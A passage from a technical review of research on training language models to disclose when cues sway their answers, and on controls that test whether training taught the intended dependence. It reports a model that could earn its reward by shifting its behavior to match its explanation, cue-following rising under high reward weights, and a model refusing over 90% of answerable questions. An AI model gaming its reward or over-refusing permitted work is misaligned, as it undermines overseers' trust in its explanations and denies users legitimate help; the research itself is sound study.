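$$-R\log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big).$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 when seeing the reasoning as well as the answer, rather than the answer alone, changes whether the simulator is right. All questions have two options, so the simulator only needs to work out whether the cue changed the answer.

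On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts score the simulator by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets, and it also helped with cues and datasets that it hadn't included. For Qwen3-235B, explaining the test in the prompt raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

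In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no without disclosing that the user's opinion had affected its answer. After training, it first argued for yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The method makes the opinion's influence visible but doesn't try to remove it, as training a model to ignore cues would.

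Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, whereas reinforcement learning alone needed more than ten. On new kinds of cue, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average rationale from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

#### Where the gains stop

The method helped much less when a language model altered the question in ways other than removing its cue. For example, the altered question might ask for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. The simulator's accuracy rose by around two points, and on two of the four main datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers instead of better reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU. Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for general alterations, and found no transfer between the two.

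Cues that argue against an option were also difficult. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such cues and tested it with the same cues on new questions, its score rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favor of an option, the score rose from 34% to 72%. The model fitted the training examples with opposing cues perfectly, so it had apparently memorized them without learning when such a cue mattered.

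In another experiment, the cue appeared only in the altered question, and the model had to describe in advance how it would react. The model had no information about which cue the simulator would see, so it guessed which one to discuss, and its reasoning was no help when the guess was wrong.

A model can also earn the reward by changing its behavior to fit its explanation. If it always defers to a professor and always says so, the simulator will predict its answers correctly. The weighting encourages this, because reasoning usually gets the highest weight when a cue has influenced the answer. Hase and Potts warn that weights above 5 can make a model follow cues more often. They chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models.

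In the donut example, the model writes the admission before the answer, so the admission may be part of what causes the answer. The explanation would then be accurate because the model acts on what it has written, which doesn't require any knowledge of a hidden process. Someone monitoring the model may not mind whether the accuracy comes from such knowledge or from the model following its own text.

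### Self-knowledge or regularities about hints

If a model had only memorized how its original version reacted to hints, its explanations would become outdated when its behavior changed. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers. Some answers changed anyway. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model described its new behavior 79% of the time for MMLU hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched its original behavior better than its current behavior.

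They also taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining how hints affected those answers. The model still correctly predicted what would happen without the hint on 90.5% of these questions. They also tested the model by copying activations from one question to another. Changes that affected the model's answer usually affected its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

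These results are strong evidence that the explanations use the model's current answers, which is a limited form of self-knowledge. A model could keep up with changes in its answers by working out its unhinted answer and comparing it with the hint, without knowing why the hint persuaded it. Guo and colleagues limit their claim to knowledge of behavior, and they trained each model on explanations for only one task.

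Changing the cue can also make a test of an explanation misleading. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the model's answer fixed and changes which wrong option the cue names. The original cue agrees with the answer and the new one contradicts it, so the experiment can't separate the cue's content from its agreement with the answer. A model that reported being influenced whenever the cue matched its answer would seem to understand the cue's effect.

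In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a better-controlled test. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, but in half of the cases the model would have given the same answer without the hint. They also trained on much more varied data. An investigating model looked for odd behavior in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

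In training, the models had to make yes-or-no predictions about whether such edits would change their behavior. The researchers then tested them on hints, which the training had not targeted. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the model said the hint mattered, first when it did and then when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same question for each model from the transcript alone.

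| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU hint | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU hint | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Training helped in every row, so what the models learned was not specific to one hint format. But if both kinds of error count equally, Opus did better in three of the four rows, even though it had no access to the other model's internal state. Part of its success on MMLU may come from recognizing correct answers, which a model is more likely to give without a hint.

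Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the comparison of how well models explain themselves and each other, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the varied prompt edits, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with the clear advantage Li and colleagues found for Qwen on hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may take more training to appear on varied tasks.

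Another possible explanation is the form of the question. Li and colleagues required the explainer to name the answer the target would give without the hint, which a model can work out for itself by answering the question. A model has much less opportunity to do this when it must make a yes-or-no judgment about how often an edit would change a long response. If so, training the two models to state their new response after each edit should restore some of the advantage.

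## Testing which dependence the training taught

The simplest way to find out whether a task requires part of its input is to train a partial-input baseline. Researchers remove that part from every training and test example, train a new model on what remains, and measure the model's accuracy.

Many of these baselines come from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer, but it often does. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, and often used words such as "no" and "sleeping" when they needed a contradiction. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that BERT reached 70.1% accuracy when trained on the hypotheses alone, compared with 88.3% when it read both sentences.

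### What a partial-input score cannot show

A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that reads the full input may not take it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with 600 edited examples. They chose examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based classifier had answered correctly, then rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the edited one put her in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times, so it would be wrong on the edited version whenever it was right on the original.

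RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI examples, answered about 73% of the edited ones correctly, so it clearly used the premise. Its accuracy was only 42% when the edit changed the correct answer from "leaves it open" to "implies", although Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. Its overall accuracy was also well below the 91% it achieved on ordinary test examples. The model probably still relied partly on the hypothesis, although the edited examples may also have been harder.

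A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either, because a shortcut can require both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues built an example by adding one code word to each sentence. When the premise contains code word A, the label is "implies" if the hypothesis contains B, "contradicts" if it contains F, and "leaves it open" if it contains D. Neither code word reveals the label alone, so both partial-input baselines miss the pattern. A model that reads both sentences can use the pattern to answer every question without understanding either sentence.

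Ablation data can contain the same kind of shortcut. In the earlier example of a dog hidden by a black patch, suppose half of the questions ask whether the dog is on the left and half ask whether it is on the right. If the dog is on each side equally often, neither the question nor the position of the patch predicts the answer on its own, but the two together always do.

Real datasets have such patterns too. When Feng and colleagues also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. For example, when that noun was "camera", the model could correctly classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, presumably because people facing a camera in SNLI are usually smiling.

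Like any high partial-input score, the mDPO researchers' result without images doesn't show that the model trained with images ignored them.

### Swapping a part instead of removing it

To test the full-input model itself, a researcher has to change its input, and a blank premise may be unfamiliar to it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoid this by borrowing a real premise from another example. Their counterfactual attentiveness test has three steps:

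1. Keep the examples for which the model predicts some relation between the two parts, such as "implies" or "contradicts".
2. Replace one part with the same part of a randomly chosen example. The two parts should now be unrelated, so the correct answer should change to a default such as "leaves it open".
3. Measure how often the model's answer changes.

The test assumes that random pairs are unrelated. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each of their ten datasets, the assumption held for 92% to 100%. They excluded SNLI because the assumption held for only 70% of its pairs. SNLI's premises are image captions, and two captions about "a man" may seem to describe the same person.

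The next table compares the partial-input baselines with the attentiveness of full-input models. RTE and MNLI are both natural language inference datasets.

| Dataset | Partial-input accuracy above always giving the most common answer | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | About 10 points | 97.0–100% |
| MNLI | 20 to 30 points | 46.9–81.8% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32 to 71 points | Above 95% |

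The reading-comprehension datasets had the strongest shortcuts, but full-input models rarely depended on them, while full-input models on MNLI often depended on its shortcuts. Ranking these datasets by a partial-input baseline would therefore have given the wrong order for how much the models had learned to depend on shortcuts.

On a set of questions about photographs, swapping the photograph changed 65.1% of the answers of BLIP, a vision-language model, while swapping the question changed 89.6%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that models attend more to images than to text, but by their own definition these numbers mean the opposite. Some unchanged answers were also legitimate, because in 4 of the 25 swapped images they checked, the correct answer was the same for both photographs, usually "no".

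A model's accuracy can rise while its attentiveness falls. When GPT-3 was given more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy on MNLI rose, but the share of its answers that changed after a swap fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized the benchmark, since it could not have memorized the randomly swapped pairs.

Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the MNLI training data with the label "leaves it open". T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the training and the test used the same kind of swap. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so the model could have learned to answer "leaves it open" whenever the two sentences are about different things. The researchers acknowledge that a model relying on shared words could get a nearly perfect score. A premise on the same topic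 that lacks the decisive fact would be a harder test, as it is for models that learn to refuse.

### The mixed record of counterfactual examples

Researchers tried to remove shortcuts by editing training examples well before the current alignment methods. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to change film reviews from negative to positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary edits. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. If horror films have mostly negative reviews, the word "horror" predicts the label in the original data. When the revised reviews are added to the originals, the word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label.

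They trained a Bi-LSTM, an older type of text network, on original reviews, revised reviews or both:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The drop to 55.7% is good evidence that the first model relied on words unrelated to sentiment. The third row is weaker evidence that training on revised reviews fixes this, because that model was already familiar with such reviews and had seen about twice as many examples. BERT lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on SNLI pairs with revised premises.

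Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, added the missing control for dataset size. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original SNLI examples, on those examples plus revisions by Kaushik and colleagues' workers (8,300 in total), or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On MNLI, whose sentences come from other sources, training with the revisions worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the 8,300 ordinary examples. The earlier benefit may therefore have come partly from having more examples.

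On one test, RoBERTa even did worse after training on the revised data than after training on either of the other sets. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct answer but may mislead models that associate negation with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened this association, as would happen if workers often added a negation to create a contradiction.

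Minimal edits also made the data more repetitive. The revised set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give another reason, based on a simplified mathematical model. Several features of a text may be valid evidence for its label, but editors may change only a few of them. Suppose a negative review contains a harsh adjective and a sarcastic remark, and an editor changes only the adjective. The remark then appears under both labels, just as "horror" does, so the model learns to ignore it. Ablation data could have the same fault. If a researcher always hides one labeled object and trains the model to refuse when it is hidden, the model may learn to ignore valid evidence elsewhere in the picture.

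Later methods therefore allowed more varied edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used looser rewrites that changed more of each review, and in some settings these worked better than human revisions. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, automated the editing by using a classifier to find the words that most influence its prediction and a language model to replace them to suit a different label. This consistently improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, often by as much as human edits did. However, their main comparisons are with methods such as synonym replacement and translation into another language and back, not with adding more ordinary examples, so they leave Huang and colleagues' objection open.

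These results complicate the case for isolating a single feature in each edit. A small edit makes it clearer which feature changed the label, but thousands of similar small edits can create a new pattern or hide other valid evidence. Varying which evidence is removed and how should reduce this problem, as long as each pair remains well controlled.

### Gains from irrelevant regions

A method can also improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to the evidence it supplies. Around 2020, several methods trained models that answer questions about images to rely on the regions people had marked as relevant. These methods improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark on which the most common answers differ between the training and test questions. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human markings with random ones, and accuracy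 improved by about as much as it had with the human markings.

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularization, meaning that the extra training objective kept the models from fitting the usual answers too closely, whichever part of the image it directed them to. A simpler penalty that used no markings came close to the best results on the same benchmark. If they had compared the methods only with an ordinary model, the higher accuracy would have looked like better use of the image.

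Training on relevant regions may still work despite this result. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that many of these models received image descriptions in which the relevant information was often missing or wrong. If the description labels a banana as a bottle, directing the model to that region teaches it little about bananas. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this in their evaluation, the methods could be much more effective. The earlier gains may still have come from regularization, but the flawed descriptions gave the models little chance to do better.

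The same control is useful for current methods. Evidence-RL already compares the relevant region with others of equal size when it calculates its reward. A further test would train a second model with a randomly chosen region labeled as relevant. If that model improved as much as the first, the reward would be helping for some reason other than teaching the model to rely on the relevant region.

### Which correlations a model uses

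A shortcut must be known before anyone can edit it out. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search and then test whether a model depends on what they find:

1. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label both in the data used for discovery and in held-out data.
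3. For each pattern, a language model edits some examples to remove it without changing the correct answer. The code checks the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. The pattern counts as used if the edits significantly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label.

On MNLI, this process reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, and this result was the same in all three training runs. The table shows some of these patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label, and a value of 1 means no association.

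| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

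By the researchers' criteria, neither model used the pattern most strongly correlated with its label. They take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation. But removing that pattern lowered the label's probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than removing the pattern above it, which did count as used by BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence for the researchers' claim, because removing three patterns that BERT used barely affected RoBERTa.

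Ravuru and Srivastava also checked that the test doesn't count every pattern as a shortcut. In film reviews, the test found words such as "stupid" and "superb", which predict the label because they express the opinion. Replacing them without changing the opinion had almost no effect on BERT, and none of the 13 patterns they tested counted as a shortcut. This check used only one training run on each of two datasets.

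Correcting the training with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test where shared words are misleading. RoBERTa, which started much higher, gained up to 4.1 points. The method can miss shortcuts that are hard to express as code, such as a writing style. When an example contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect of each one may be too large.

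The search also works on preference data, even without a model to test. In the safety questions of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, every response that matched a pattern for apologetic refusals was preferred. A researcher could run the same search on ablation pairs before training, and it should easily find a phrase such as "the image is completely black" that appears only in rejected responses.

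### Averaging over cues at test time

If a researcher knows the cue but can't retrain the model, another option is to vary the cue and average the answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, study how to do this. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the prompt ends with a user's opinion that it is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the user is unsure. An editor writes a version $\tau(x, s)$ of the prompt $x$ with each possible cue $s$, and the final prediction is

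$$f_w(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x, s)),$$

where $M$ is the model's probability that the solution is correct and the weights $w_s$ sum to one. The cue in the original prompt no longer matters as long as the weights don't depend on it.

The difficult part is choosing the weights. Let $z$ be the content of the prompt that bears on the answer, here the problem and its solution. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best weight for each cue is how often it accompanied such content in training:

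$$w_s^*(x) = P_{train}(s \mid z).$$

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly and that an edit changes only the cue. Then $M(\tau(x, s)) = P_{train}(\text{correct} \mid z, s)$, and averaging over the cues with these weights gives $P_{train}(\text{correct} \mid z)$, the best prediction from the content alone.

The weights depend on the training data, so Matton and colleagues conclude that a researcher who has only the trained model and unlabeled test examples generally can't identify them. They don't prove this last step separately, but a constructed example with two opinions shows why it holds. Suppose the model gives a solution a 75% chance of being correct when the user approves of it and a 25% chance when the user doesn't. Two different training histories would produce exactly these predictions:

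| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Users approved of correct solutions | 75% | 50% |
| Users approved of incorrect solutions | 25% | 10% |
| Best weight for the approving version | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Best prediction for this solution | 50% | 37.5% |

If the opinions in the test data are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct, unlabeled examples fit both histories equally well. The researcher can measure how strongly the opinion changes the model's output, since that is the same in both columns, but can't tell which prediction is right. This also matters for consistency training, which needs a target answer, because a counterfactual comparison can show that a model depends on a cue without showing what the model should answer instead.

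Even removing the cue doesn't guarantee the right answer. In the main experiments, Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which the user called 95% of the incorrect solutions and only 5% of the correct ones incorrect. The next table gives the average AUC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their Select-CTTA procedure chooses between equal weights and weights based on the probability the model assigns to each edited prompt.

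| Method | Opinions reversed | Opinions uninformative | Opinions as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| Opinion removed | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.707 |

The averaging stopped misleading opinions from influencing the models, but it also removed the benefit of reliable ones, as the last column shows. Consistency training has the same drawback when cues are correct.

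Replacing every opinion with "I'm unsure" gave an AUC of 0.700, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 45 percentage points, compared with 15 for equal weights. In the training data, "I'm unsure" was 19 times as common with correct solutions as with incorrect ones, so wording that seems neutral to a person may still be informative to a model. Removing the opinion gave an average error of 31 points, perhaps because the models had never trained on a prompt without one.

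### A table of controls

Each control in the table addresses a particular shortcut, so showing that training taught the intended dependence usually takes several controls. The first three require training another model, and the others need only new test inputs. A control is much less useful if training used the same edit, as with T5-large and the swapped premises.

| Procedure | Shortcut it exposes | Example of a result |
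|---|---|---|
| Train on the same data without the ablated part | Lowering the loss through wording or the language prior | In the mDPO study, plain DPO scored about the same without images |
| Train with irrelevant regions marked as evidence | Improving through regularization | Shrestha and colleagues found similar gains with random markings |
| Train on an equal number of ordinary examples | Improving because there are more data | Huang and colleagues found that ordinary examples worked as well as edited ones |
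| Hide an irrelevant region of equal size | Reacting to any missing region | In Evidence-RL, the relevant region mattered more in 63.4% of counting questions |
| Use a removal operator that was not in the training data | Recognizing the removal trace | PINTO, trained with hidden or scrambled rationales, lost only 2.6 points with fluent ones for another question |
| Swap in the same part from another example | Ignoring that part | T5-large changed 71.5% of its answers on MNLI |
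| Give cues that are correct | Ignoring all cues | Consistency training weakened correct cues at least as much as wrong ones |
| Move the cue to a new position | Ignoring text only in its usual place | ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following when the cue came last |
| Give blank inputs that call for refusal | Answering whatever the input | After DPO with black images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered on 99.7% of them, up from 45.8% |
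| Give answerable questions along with unanswerable ones | Refusing too often | A model trained with TrustAlign handled 97.6% of unanswerable questions correctly, but only 9.7% of answerable ones |
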